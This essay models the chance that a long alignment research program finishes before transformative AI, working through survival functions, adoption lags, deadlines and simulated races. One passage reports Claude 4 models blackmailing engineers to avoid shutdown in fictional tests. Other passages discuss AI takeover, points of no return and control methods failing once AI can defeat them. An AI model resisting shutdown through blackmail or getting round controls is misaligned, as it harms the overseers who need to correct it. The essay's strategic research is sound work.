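# Estimating whether an alignment research program will finish before transformative AI arrives

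## Two uncertain dates and the question they raise

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. Some of it takes weeks, as when engineers find an unwanted behavior in a model and train it out before release. Other alignment work belongs to long programs that even their supporters expect to take many years to produce a usable method. Many forecasters expect transformative AI within years. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), uses that term for AI that changes the world drastically, for instance because it could take over if it were misaligned, or because it doubles the rate of technological progress. A method for aligning such AI does little good if it arrives after the AI does, so anyone who funds a long program or thinks of joining one has to ask how likely it is to finish in time.

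The *completion time*, R, is the number of years from now until the program's result is in use where it matters. R may be infinite, since some programs never succeed. The *deadline*, T, is the number of years from now until the AI event after which the result can no longer help. Nobody knows R or T, so we can only estimate the probability that the program finishes before the deadline, P(R < T), which we call the *chance of finishing in time*.

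### Programs that need many years

A *slow program* is an alignment research program that needs many years before it yields a usable method. Agent foundations, the oldest example, is the mostly mathematical study of what it means for a system to hold beliefs, pursue goals and make decisions, even when the system can reason about itself and change itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, made this its main focus in 2013 and turned to more engineering-heavy work in 2017. By January 2024, it had put policy and public communication ahead of all research, partly because its staff had come to doubt that technical work would succeed soon enough unless policy gave the field more time (MIRI, 2024).

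Another slow program aims to fully reverse-engineer neural networks, so that people can explain the steps by which a network turns its input into its output. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends this aim but acknowledges that it may be impossible. One reader who agreed with the post wrote that an agenda should count as promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labor.

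Research on formal guarantees seeks mathematical proof that a system stays within stated limits. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at the British government research agency ARIA, builds tools for such proofs. Its director, Nora Ammann, reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that the program moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building tools because frontier AI had advanced faster than the 2024 plan assumed. The funding runs to the end of 2027, but Ammann expects other people to produce the most consequential applications after that.

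Some researchers doubt that such a program is needed. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he expects current strategies to be enough, though the article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. This dispute is about how much a finished program would be worth, and resolving it would not change the odds that the program finishes. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) similarly distinguishes how probable an AI timeline is from how much good a given strategy would do if that timeline came true.

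### What two medians leave out

A *probability distribution* over dates assigns a probability to each date on which something might happen, and these probabilities add up to 100 percent. The *median* is the date that the event is equally likely to come before or after. People who talk about AI timelines usually quote only the median. But a program whose median finish date is later than the median arrival date of transformative AI could still finish first, so comparing the two medians isn't enough to conclude that the program will be too late.

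In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years researchers would be able to look inside even a very advanced model and reliably diagnose its problems. He also thought that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He argued that a lead of one or two years over China, which he hoped export controls on chips would secure, could decide whether the diagnostic tool works when it matters. If both forecasts were fixed dates, the tool would arrive too late, so a gain that small can be decisive only if the two ranges overlap. They may well overlap, because "as soon as" gives the early end of a forecast without giving a central estimate.

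The size of the overlap depends on the spread of the forecasts, not just their medians. Suppose a program needs exactly 10 years and the deadline has a median of 3.5 years from now. A forecaster who is certain that the deadline falls between 3 and 4 years from now must give the program no chance of finishing in time. Another forecaster with the same median might put a quarter of the probability on dates more than 10 years away, which gives the program a 25 percent chance. In this example, knowing only the medians, we can conclude that the chance is somewhere between 0 and 50 percent. It can't be higher because half of the probability is on dates before 3.5 years.

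Published forecasts tend to stretch further on the late side, and slow programs depend on those later dates for their chance of finishing first. In mid-2026 the community on the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of November 2030 for the first general AI system, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. That range starts less than three years before the median and ends almost six years after it.

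Completion times are uncertain too. One reader of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* on LessWrong replied that people might solve technical alignment within 10 years, and perhaps much sooner, since only some 10 to 20 researchers had ever formed an original line of attack. A program might, for example, have a 49 percent chance of a breakthrough that finishes it in 1 year and otherwise take 10 years, which makes its median 10 years. The deadline might have a 51 percent chance of coming in 3.5 years and otherwise come in a century, which makes its median 3.5 years. If the two dates are independent, the program finishes first whenever the deadline is late (49 percent), and also when the deadline is early but the breakthrough happens (51 percent of 49 percent, or about 25 percent), for a total of 74 percent. These numbers are contrived, but they show that a program can be likely to finish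 before the deadline even when its median is much later.

A program that may never succeed may have no median completion date. If its chance of ever succeeding is 40 percent, there is no date by which it is 50 percent likely to have finished. The probability that it finishes before transformative AI arrives is still well defined, and lies between 0 and 40 percent.

In the comments under *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, one reader said that some people treat their most likely outcome as certain and therefore undervalue research that would pay off in other cases. Another reader objected that short timelines do devalue such research, at least a bit. These views are compatible. An early median date for transformative AI usually lowers a slow program's chance of finishing in time, but the size of the reduction has to be calculated.

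### The survival function, the hazard rate and a running example

That calculation is easiest with the deadline's *survival function*, S(t), which is the probability that the deadline has not arrived by time t. The name comes from studies of how long patients survive. The function starts at 100 percent and can only stay level or fall. A program that needs exactly t years finishes in time with probability S(t).

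The *hazard rate* describes the same forecast from the point of view of someone still waiting. It is the chance per year that the deadline arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. The simplest assumption is that it never changes. With a constant hazard of 0.2 a year, every short stretch of time removes the same fraction of whatever probability is left, and the survival function comes out as

S(t) = e^(−0.2t),

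where e is about 2.718. The median is the time at which S(t) equals one half, which is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 0.2, or about 3.5 years.

| Years from now (t) | Chance that the deadline has arrived | Survival function S(t) | Chance of arrival in the next year, if it has not arrived yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 18% |
| 1 | 18% | 82% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 39% | 61% | 18% |
| 3.5 | 50% | 50% | 18% |
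| 5 | 63% | 37% | 18% |
| 10 | 86% | 14% | 18% |
| 20 | 98% | 2% | 18% |

The last column shows 18 percent rather than 20 because the hazard of 0.2 applies continuously, to a remaining probability that shrinks during the year. The column gives the chance that the deadline falls within the next year if transformative AI has not yet arrived, which is easy to confuse with today's chance that it falls in a particular year. Today's chance that it falls in the eleventh year is only 2.5 percent, because it will most likely have come earlier. If transformative AI has not arrived by the end of year 10, the chance for the following year is still 18 percent, the same as in year one.

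Suppose two hypothetical programs face this deadline. At today's speed, the slow one needs 10 years of work and the fast one needs 2.5. According to the table, the slow program has a 14 percent chance of finishing in time (13.5 before rounding), and the fast program has a 61 percent chance. If we compared them only with the median deadline, we would conclude that the fast program finishes in time and the slow one doesn't. We would miss the fast program's chance of about 39 percent of finishing late and the slow program's smaller chance of finishing in time.

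These numbers are illustrative. The 10 years and the 2.5 don't come from a survey, and the hazard of 0.2 is a round figure that keeps the arithmetic simple. It gives a median close to the one on Metaculus but much earlier than Ord's. Robert Wiblin, summarizing an interview with Ord in August 2026, gives Ord's median as 2038 and describes it as a date for the alignment deadline. The choice of hazard matters more to the slow program. Lowering it to 0.1 would raise the slow program's chance of finishing in time from 14 to 37 percent, and the fast program's from 61 to 78 percent.

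### How the question came up

Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive are much more common than forecasts of when alignment will be solved. *Safety timelines* (2022), from the safety group Apart Research, describes a meeting in London that summer where fourteen people discussed the future of AI safety. They drew their timelines for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work) on a whiteboard, then tried to do the same for solving alignment. Very few of them had ever thought about when alignment would be solved, and the few who drew a line ended it in 2037, fifteen years away. The paper also includes a survey that asked readers how the field should measure its progress.

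In the post, Apart Research also estimated the chance that the solution would come before AGI. It represented the completion date by a bell curve centered on 2037 with a standard deviation of 10 years, then drew random dates from that curve and from the Metaculus forecast for "weak" AGI (a lower bar than general AI). The solution came first in about 59 percent of the draws. Apart Research then used the curve to adjust the risk of an AI catastrophe, which averaged about 29 percent across 24 published estimates. It assumed that a solution, once found, would have a 90 percent chance of working. If AGI came in 2037, there would be a 50 percent chance of a solution by then and so a 45 percent chance of a working one, which would cut the risk from 29 percent to about 16. Apart Research concedes in a footnote that many of the 24 estimates already allow for safety research, in which case the adjustment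 counts that research twice.

Apart Research offered the bell curve only as an illustration, and it isn't suitable for more than that. It places about 7 percent of the probability before 2022, when alignment was plainly unsolved, and it gives little information about how long research takes. A reader suggested a better basis, which was to find old grants from American science and defense agencies for similar problems and look up how long the work took. The 59 percent estimate also depended heavily on the AGI forecast at the time. By mid-2026, the Metaculus median for weak AGI was September 2027. With AGI fixed at that date, the same bell curve gives the solution an 18 percent chance of coming first, and about 15 of those 18 points come from dates before mid-2026, which had already passed.

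In 2023, an entry in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy used a more formal model to simulate the race between alignment and catastrophe thousands of times. In 2026, Ord asked how people should plan when their timelines span decades.

In 2024, Metaculus forecasters also answered the question directly, giving a 1 percent chance that anyone would solve the "control problem" before the creation of weak AGI. The gap between 59 percent and 1 percent is far too large for the shape of a curve to explain. Part of it reflects an earlier expected date for AGI. Much of the rest probably comes from the word "solve", which can mean either a method that improves the odds or a complete and permanent answer, and from the choice of weak AGI as the deadline, since alignment research might still do a great deal of good after that.

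## Defining what counts as finished and what counts as too late

People who disagree about whether a program will finish in time may be comparing different events. A mathematician might call a program finished once the main theorem has a proof, while an engineer at an AI company would wait for a method that works on the company's newest model. One forecaster might set the deadline at the day AI can do all of a company's coding, and another at the day AI could take over the world. These events may be years apart, so the choice between them can change the answer as much as the forecast does.

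### From a theorem to a method in use

A *theoretical result* shows that an approach would work under stated assumptions. In agent foundations, this might be a theorem about how a system can change itself without changing its goals. A *working method* is a procedure that engineers can run on a real model, along with tests of whether it does what the theory predicts. *Adoption* happens when the developers who train the strongest systems use the method on those systems. The completion time R is the time until adoption, because a theorem doesn't protect anyone unless developers use it. Supporters who say that a program needs 10 years may be thinking only of the theorem, so it helps to ask which stage they mean.

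R also depends on how many developers have to adopt the method. If one company's misaligned system could cause a catastrophe by itself, R runs until the last company able to build such a system has adopted the method. That could be long after the first company adopts it.

Estimates of the time from idea to adoption are rough. In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher johnswentworth estimated that it would take about 18 months to implement whatever idea is best at the time, run some basic tests and deploy it. He thought the true figure was probably under 6 months, but chose a longer one because people tend to underestimate how long projects take. He concluded that unless AGI is less than about 18 months away, researchers should choose their work as if they had plenty of time, and that whether AGI is 10 years away or 100 makes little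 difference to most of their decisions.

A reader posting as sudo objected that some alignment ideas are worth developing only on certain timelines. Work on defining agency, for example, might prove very useful, but only after a long period of work. johnswentworth replied that foundational progress usually comes from removing an obstacle that many approaches share, so it should bring benefits along the way.

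If a program is worth nothing until it is complete, the arithmetic supports sudo. With a constant hazard and a median AGI arrival 10 years away, an 18-month project has a 90 percent chance of finishing in time, or 99 percent if the median is 100 years away. For a 10-year program, the same change raises the chance from 50 to 93 percent. The distance to AGI hardly matters for the short project, as johnswentworth says, but it greatly changes the long program's chance of finishing.

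The 18-month figure comes from a rule of thumb about software. According to johnswentworth, complicated projects that take longer have usually run into an unsolved research problem or bad management. His figure therefore assumes that no research problem remains. That is reasonable for a method that already works on real models but optimistic for a theorem, because trying to turn a theorem into a method may well uncover new problems.

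The models also change while researchers work. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) found that the language models in published evaluations had a median age of 15.6 months at publication. Where the model's lineage could be traced, 91 percent of the evaluations covered a model that already had a successor. These figures reflect a delay in publishing, and a developer may adopt a method before any paper appears. But a published demonstration usually concerns an old model, so a developer would want to repeat it on a new one, and the repeat could fail. In the comments under johnswentworth's post, Daniel Paleka warned that interpretability methods for transformers, the design behind today's language models, might not work at all on other designs.

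Adoption is probably easiest when the researchers work for the developer. Steen, Le and colleagues describe how Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes took badly misaligned actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. The company concluded it had to improve its safety training. It still had to find the cause, but it already had the models, the training process and a reason to act. An outside group with a new theory might have none of these.

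### What an 18-month lag costs

With the running hazard of 0.2 a year, a lag is simple to include. If a program takes t years to produce a working method and adoption takes another L years, its chance of finishing in time is

S(t + L) = e^(−0.2(t + L)) = S(t) × e^(−0.2L).

For a lag of 18 months, L is 1.5 and the last factor is e^(−0.3), or about 0.74. Suppose that the slow program's 10 years and the fast program's 2.5 years cover only the work needed for a working method:

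| Adoption lag | Multiplier | Slow program's chance | Fast program's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 14% | 61% |
| 6 months | 0.90 | 12% | 55% |
| 18 months | 0.74 | 10% | 45% |
| 5 years | 0.37 | 5% | 22% |

An 18-month lag reduces each program's chance of finishing in time by 26 percent of its original value. The proportion is the same for both because, under a constant hazard, transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in any 18-month period if it hasn't already arrived. The fast program loses more percentage points, about 16 against 3.5, because its chance was higher to begin with.

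The lag should be counted only once. Unless a lag is stated, the 10 years and the 2.5 years in the running example already include the time to adoption, so the original 14 and 61 percent do not change.

### Candidate deadlines

Whether an alignment method comes too late depends on what AI can do by then, so the deadline has to be an event rather than a calendar date. Some AI policy proposals are also tied to events. An article from the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2024) discusses "tripwire capabilities", AI abilities dangerous enough to call for strong and possibly costly protections. It notes that most attempts to identify them have come from AI companies, which have explained little about how they chose them.

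The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, defines several milestones unusually precisely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) later defined the Automated Coder more plainly, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) did the same for the Superhuman AI Researcher. The table pairs each milestone with a kind of program whose deadline it might be.

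| Milestone | Meaning | A program that might have this deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding | A method for catching sabotage in code that AI writes |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | A method for training the first automated researchers to be trustworthy |
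| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | AI matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work | A method for supervising AI across all kinds of expert work |
| Superintelligence | AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | A theory of how to align systems far more capable than people |

The AI Futures Project also gives each milestone a test, set in today's world. An Automated Coder, using 5 percent of a project's computing power, would have to keep the project moving as fast as human coders could without AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to choose and interpret experiments as well as a staff of copies of the best researcher. A Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI would have to be able to automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States, given three months and the resources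 of a large technology company. An AI could pass the coding test and still choose experiments badly, so a program whose deadline is a later milestone might have considerably more time.

Ord's definition of transformative AI is looser. Writing for Forethought, he set the threshold at dramatic change to civilization because plans that mature after that point are likely to be disrupted. His examples include AI that is able to take over, has doubled the rate of technological progress, or has made half of all people permanently unemployable. This definition works well for someone deciding whether to start a PhD or found an organization, since any of these changes could upset such a plan. It is less suitable for a particular technical method, because mass unemployment would appear only after people had put AI to work, which might be years apart from when AI became able to take over.

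Methods for controlling a misaligned AI work only while the AI can't defeat them, so the arrival of AI able to take over is a natural deadline for these methods. That point is hard to observe, and it depends on the defenses around the AI as well as the AI's abilities, so better security would delay it.

Even that deadline may be too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that the date that matters is the *point of no return*, when people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. In one example, a developer has a superhuman system safely confined but doesn't know how to align it. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there isn't enough time to persuade them of the danger. The takeover might take years, but nobody can prevent it anymore. In another example, AI is still weak at everything except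 persuasion, but AI persuasion has made politics so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

The point of no return is the closest match to the definition of T, but people disagree about how to recognize it. *AI timelines and points of no return* discusses an essay that proposes a "soft" version, at which people could still turn the AI systems off in theory but no longer have the geopolitical will. One reader objected that political will comes and goes, so it could return after being lost. The essayist replied that he meant a stage at which no independent will to govern remains. Kokotajlo adds that influence might be lost gradually over several years, in which case no single day is the right one.

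We can choose an observable milestone and then estimate how long before or after it the method would stop being useful. With the running example's hazard of 0.2 per year, setting the deadline one year before the milestone multiplies the chance of finishing in time by e^(−0.2), or about 0.82, so the slow program's chance falls from 14 percent to 11 percent. Adding a year to the completion time has the same effect, so the two adjustments are easy to confuse. If the deadline is the last date on which developers could *begin* to adopt the method, it already allows for the adoption lag, so R should end when the method works.

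### When automated research is the deadline and when it is help

A method for training the first automated researchers has to be ready before developers train them, which may be some months before anyone announces a Superhuman AI Researcher. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align such a system, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put people in an extremely bad position. A method that arrived after those successors were built would be too late for its main use.

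There may be more time to finish a theory for aligning superintelligence, because automated researchers could continue the work, as *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* proposes for agent foundations. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests aiming first for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that this can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, and he thinks it is probably much easier. He also expects that any AI capable of causing a loss of control would be capable of such research. If so, somebody will probably have AI that can do this for at least a while before control is lost, though they may fail to get it to do the research honestly.

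The period in which AI can greatly improve safety work but can't yet disempower humanity could be short. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith calls this period a "sweet spot" and is unsure how long it would last or whether people could make use of it. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that there will be no clear gap in time between AI that can do expert research by itself and the later stages of AI development, so people can't count on an AI scientist to solve the safety problem for them.

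The deadline for a theory of superintelligence therefore depends on whether the first automated researchers are trustworthy. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that they are, independent of when they arrive, and that the theory would then remain useful for two years after their arrival. If they are untrustworthy, the deadline is their arrival. Applying the running hazard to their arrival gives the slow program a 14 percent chance of finishing in time if they are untrustworthy and S(8), or 20 percent, if they are trustworthy. The average is about 17 percent, before counting any research that the AI does. The running example uses one deadline for both programs to keep the comparison simple, but a real comparison may need two.

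### Never finishing and finishing late

Some programs would fail even if the deadline never came. The theory might rest on a false assumption, or developers might refuse to use a method that makes their models much worse. Let p be the probability that a program ever reaches adoption, and let F(t) be the probability that it has done so by year t, *given* that it ever will. Then

P(R ≤ t) = p × F(t).

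As t grows, this probability levels off at p instead of climbing to 100 percent. The remaining 1 − p is the probability that R is infinite, and each stage can contribute to it. If a program has a 50 percent chance of ever producing a working method, and there is an 80 percent chance that developers ever adopt the method if it exists, then p is 40 percent.

Medical statisticians call this kind of model a *mixture cure model*. Ordinary time-to-event models assume that everyone would eventually experience the event. *Using mixture cure models to address algorithmic bias in diagnostic timing* explains that this assumption fails for autism diagnosis, because many children will never be autistic however long doctors follow them. *No cure for cure models* describes how statisticians assign an infinite event time to patients who are immune to the event, just as R is infinite for a program that never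 succeeds.

Data alone may not distinguish programs that will never finish from those that will finish late. The paper on *survextrap*, a software package for extending survival curves, notes that the same curve can arise if some people have no risk or if everyone has the same risk, which falls toward zero. Similarly, a list of old research programs that are still unfinished wouldn't show which were hopeless and which were merely slow. An estimate of p has to draw on other evidence, such as whether the mathematical problem seems to have a solution and whether developers would want the method.

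If the slow program has a 40 percent chance of ever succeeding (p) and takes exactly 10 years when it does, its chance of finishing in time is 40 percent of the 13.5 percent chance that the deadline is more than 10 years away, or about 5 percent. It has a 35 percent chance of finishing late and a 60 percent chance of never finishing. A later deadline could reduce the chance of finishing late but not the chance of never finishing.

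Lengthening the schedule is a poor way to express doubt about success, because it gives different results from p when the hazard changes. Under the running hazard, a 10-year program with a p of 40 percent has a 5 percent chance, and so does a program certain to succeed after 14.6 years. If the hazard fell to 0.1, the first would have a 15 percent chance and the second 23 percent. If the deadline never came, the first would still have only a 40 percent chance of finishing, while the second would be certain to finish. Lengthening the schedule and also multiplying by p would count the same doubt twice.

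## Computing the chance of finishing in time

The slow program in the running example takes exactly 10 years, but nobody knows a completion time that precisely. Suppose instead that the program is equally likely to take 5 years or 15. If it takes 5 years, its chance of finishing before the deadline is S(5), or 37 percent. If it takes 15, the chance is S(15), or 5 percent. The overall chance is the average of the two, about 21 percent.

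The same method works for any set of possible completion times. We multiply the probability of each one by the chance that the deadline has not arrived by then, and add up the results. If the program could finish at any moment, the sum becomes an integral over all times r from zero onward:

P(R < T) = ∫ f(r) S(r) dr.

Here f(r) is the *probability density* of the completion time, so f(r) multiplied by a very short stretch of time is the probability that the program finishes during that stretch. The chance of finishing in time is the average of S(R) over the possible values of R. Cases where the program never finishes add zero to this average, so we average S(R) over the cases where it finishes and multiply by p, the chance that it ever does.

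The formula assumes that the two dates are *independent*, meaning that knowing when the program finishes wouldn't change our estimate of when the deadline comes. Otherwise S(5) would be the wrong number for a program that finishes in year 5, because AI might also tend to arrive early in the futures where the program finishes that early. One reader of *Safety timelines* thought independence very unlikely. It is still the easiest place to start, since we can then see how much any link between the dates changes the answer.

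Reliability engineers use the same calculation to find the chance that a part will hold. In a *stress-strength model*, both the strength of the part and the stress on it are uncertain, and the part holds if its strength exceeds the stress. For a research program, the completion time corresponds to the stress and the deadline to the strength. The standard book is *The stress-strength model and its generalizations* by Kotz, Lumelʹskiĭ and Pensky (2003). *Interference Theory for Stress and Strength*, lecture notes from Auburn University, derives the formula by finding the chance that the strength exceeds each possible stress, then averaging.

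The notes also do the calculation in the other direction, taking each possible strength and finding the chance that the stress falls below it. For us, that means taking each possible deadline and finding the chance that the program has finished by then. Both directions give the same answer, and the second is easier when the deadline forecast is a short list of dates.

The two roles are easy to mix up. *Transmuted logistic-exponential distribution* (2026), a statistics paper, first uses Y for strength and X for stress, then swaps the letters when it works out its own case. In the running example, the same swap would turn the slow program's 14 percent chance into 86 percent.

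### Four assumptions about the completion time

In every row of this table, the average completion time is 10 years for the slow program and 2.5 years for the fast one, and the deadline has a constant hazard of 0.2 a year. Only the spread of completion times around the average changes.

| Assumption about the completion time | Slow program's chance | Fast program's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the average | 13.5% | 61% |
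| Anywhere from half the average to one and a half times the average, with equal probability | 16% | 61% |
| Two stages in a row, each with a constant hazard of finishing | 25% | 64% |
| One stage with a constant hazard of finishing | 33% | 67% |

The first row is just S(10) and S(2.5). In the second row, the slow program takes between 5 and 15 years, and the average of S over that range is

(S(5) − S(15)) / (0.2 × 10) = (0.368 − 0.050) / 2 = 0.159.

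The last row gives the program a constant hazard too. A waiting time with a constant hazard λ follows an *exponential distribution*, whose density Sheffield, in *Exponential random variables*, gives as λe^(−λr). An average wait of 10 years means a hazard of 0.1, so the slow program's chance is

∫ 0.1 e^(−0.1r) × e^(−0.2r) dr = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 1/3.

While both events are still to come, the deadline is twice as likely as completion to happen next, so completion comes first one time in three. Lecture notes titled *Exponential Distribution and Poisson Processes* state that, for any number of independent events with constant hazards, the chance that a given event comes first is its hazard divided by the sum of all the hazards. If the slow program also had a hazard of 0.05 a year of permanently losing its funding, its chance of finishing in time would fall to 0.1 / 0.35, or 29 percent.

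The third row uses this rule twice. Suppose the slow program must prove a theorem and then turn it into a method, and each stage takes 5 years on average. Each stage has a hazard of 0.2, equal to the deadline's, so the theorem has a 50 percent chance of coming before the deadline. If it does, the method also has a 50 percent chance, because the deadline's hazard is the same however long the theorem took. The program therefore has a 25 percent chance of finishing both stages in time. Splitting the same 10-year average into more stages makes the total time more predictable and lowers the chance, to 16 percent with ten stages and toward 13.5 percent as the number of stages grows.

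These differences are large, so the choice of row matters. The one-stage assumption gives a program expected to take 10 years almost a 10 percent chance of finishing within the first year. Of the 33 percent chance it gives of finishing in time, 26 percentage points come from cases where the program finishes within 5 years. That might be reasonable for a program that needs only a single insight, which could come at any time, but it is much too optimistic for one that has to build tools, test them and persuade developers to use them.

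The chance of finishing in time also depends on whether "10 years" is an average or a median. An exponential distribution with an average of 10 years has a median of 6.9 years. If 10 years is the median, the slow program's chance under the one-stage assumption is 26 percent instead of 33.

### When uncertainty about the finish date helps

In every row with some spread, the slow program has a better chance of finishing in time than it would if it took exactly 10 years. Finishing 5 years early would raise its chance from 13.5 to 37 percent, a gain of 23 points, while finishing 5 years late would lower it to 5 percent, a loss of about 9. The gain is larger because S(t) falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Such a curve is *convex*, and by Jensen's inequality, the average value of a convex function is at least as large as its value at the average input.

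The gain depends on how much the curve bends over the range. In one example from Auburn University, a part's strength follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1,000 megapascals (a unit of pressure), and the stress is equally likely to be anything from 200 to 500. The part has a 70.7 percent chance of holding, compared with 70.5 percent if the stress were exactly 350. The curve is almost straight over that range, so the spread makes hardly any difference, as with the fast program in the second row.

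Economists have studied a similar effect in *time lotteries*, which pay a fixed prize on a random date. In the usual model of how people value the future, a prize loses the same fraction of its value with each year of delay, so its value falls along a curve with the same shape as S(t). Anyone who follows this model must prefer a random payment date to a known date equal to its average. *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience* (2020) reports that almost all participants in an experiment with real rewards violated this rule. This is some reason to calculate a program's chance of finishing in time instead of trusting a feeling that an unpredictable program must be a worse bet.

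A wider spread of possible durations improves the program's chance only if the program might finish early. If 10 years is the best case and the program could take anything up to 20, its chance is 6 percent, less than half of what it would be at exactly 10 years. Widening a forecast only on the late side also raises the average duration.

The shape of the deadline forecast matters too. If the deadline were certain to fall 12 years from now, a program that took exactly 10 years would always finish in time, while one equally likely to take any length of time between 5 and 15 years would finish in time only 70 percent of the time. A hazard that starts low and rises can also favor the program with the predictable duration, because S(t) then stays high for a while before dropping.

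People may also be uncertain about a program's speed rather than directly about its duration. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI lab that has to build up enough safety knowledge to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling. Gan fits the productivity of safety research to judgments by the AI Futures Project. At that productivity, the lab needs at least 17.2 months, even with all its computing power on safety research, and it has at most 30 months. If the research were half as productive, the lab would need more than 34 months and would miss the deadline. It can finish in time only if productivity is at least 57 percent of the fitted value. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

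Suppose each program is equally likely to run at half or one and a half times its expected speed. The slow program then takes either 20 years or 6.7, and its chance of finishing in time is 14.1 percent, barely above the original 13.5. The fast program's chance falls from 61 to 54 percent. Running at half speed adds more years than running at one and a half times the speed saves, so the average completion time rises. That increase nearly cancels the gain from the spread in completion times for the slow program and outweighs it for the fast one.

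We can also use the formula backward, to find what a published probability implies about completion times. According to Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, an essay from April 2022, forecasters on the site gave a 10 percent chance that the control problem would be solved before the first AGI, and their median date for AGI was 2037. If the hazard of AGI is constant, that median implies a hazard of about 0.046 a year. The 10 percent would then fit a solution that takes exactly 50 years, a solution with a constant hazard and an average wait of 195 years, or a problem that is 90 percent likely to be unsolvable and otherwise quick to solve. We can't tell from the probability alone which of these very different views of alignment research the forecasters held.

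### Simulating the two dates

A few other pairs of distributions have simple formulas. One that suits waiting times is the *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. If both times are lognormal, Auburn University's formula becomes

P(R < T) = Φ( ln(m_T / m_R) / √(σ_T² + σ_R²) ),

where m_T and m_R are the medians, σ_T and σ_R are the standard deviations of the logarithms, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With medians of 3.5 years for the deadline and 10 years for the program, the chance is 7 percent if both values of σ are 0.5 and 23 percent if both are 1. At a σ of 0.5, about two thirds of the probability lies within a factor of 1.6 of the median, and at a σ of 1 it lies within a factor of 2.7.

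Real forecasts often fit no standard curve. The deadline forecast may be a histogram from a website, and the program may have several stages, any of which could fail. In such cases we can simulate the two dates:

1. Draw a completion time. If the program might never succeed, first draw a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is greater than p, the chance of ever succeeding, record the program as never finishing.
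2. Draw a deadline from its own forecast, without regard to the completion time. For a constant hazard of 0.2, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and set T = −ln(u) / 0.2.
3. Count a win if the completion time is earlier than the deadline.
4. Repeat many times, and divide the number of wins by the number of attempts.

Suppose the program could take anything from 5 to 15 years and the first draw gives 11.2 years. If u is 0.30, the deadline comes after 6.0 years and the program is late. If u is 0.05, the deadline comes after 15.0 years and the program finishes in time. Over many draws, the share that finish in time should settle near the 16 percent in the table. Running a case with a known answer first, such as the one-third chance for two constant hazards, will often expose a mistake in the code.

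The result varies a little from run to run. If the true chance is q, the typical error after N draws is √(q(1 − q)/N). When q is 16 percent, the error is about 1.2 percentage points after 1,000 draws and 0.4 after 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many draws. If we know S(t), it is quicker to draw only completion times and average S(R), which removes the random error from drawing deadlines.

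Taking more draws does not improve the inputs. Apart Research printed the 59 percent estimate from its illustrative bell curve as 58.73 percent, but the digits after the decimal point give no information about the world.

### A race model from 2023

Most models of AI risk don't include the timing of events. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates searched forums on the subject and found eleven models explicit enough to reproduce. One was Carlsmith's 2021 model, and the other ten were reviews that put new numbers into its structure. The model multiplies the probabilities of six steps leading to an AI catastrophe before 2070. One step covers how hard it is to build aligned AI, but the model can't represent alignment being solved partway through, because nothing in it happens at a particular time.

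Bates, who posts as Froolow, added the dates in an entry to Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest. In this version, the outcome depends on which of three events happens first. One is a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, which requires each of Carlsmith's steps to happen, with time passing between them. Another is the discovery of an alignment solution so complete that the risk from out-of-control AI drops to zero. The third is some other catastrophe, which could be a permanent totalitarian takeover at any time, extinction from another cause after the invention of AI, or the deliberate use of AI to kill or subjugate people.

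Bates simulated the race thousands of times. Each run used times drawn at random from answers to a survey that Bates had conducted in 2022. Bates kept the probability of each step fixed at the survey average, so that any change in the result would come from the new structure. Some respondents gave no date for alignment. Bates took this to mean they thought it impossible, and made it impossible in the runs that drew their answers, which has the same effect as an infinite R.

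The survey had 42 respondents, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Their median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Bates asked, and their median date for alignment was 2060. If each event had a constant hazard rate consistent with its median, alignment would come first about 47 percent of the time, although comparing the medians alone suggests it would come just too late.

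The individual answers also show how much the choice of deadline matters. Only one respondent expected alignment before the *invention* of AI, while about 20 percent of the responses put it strictly before the *catastrophe*. Among people who thought alignment possible within a century, 65 percent expected it before the catastrophe.

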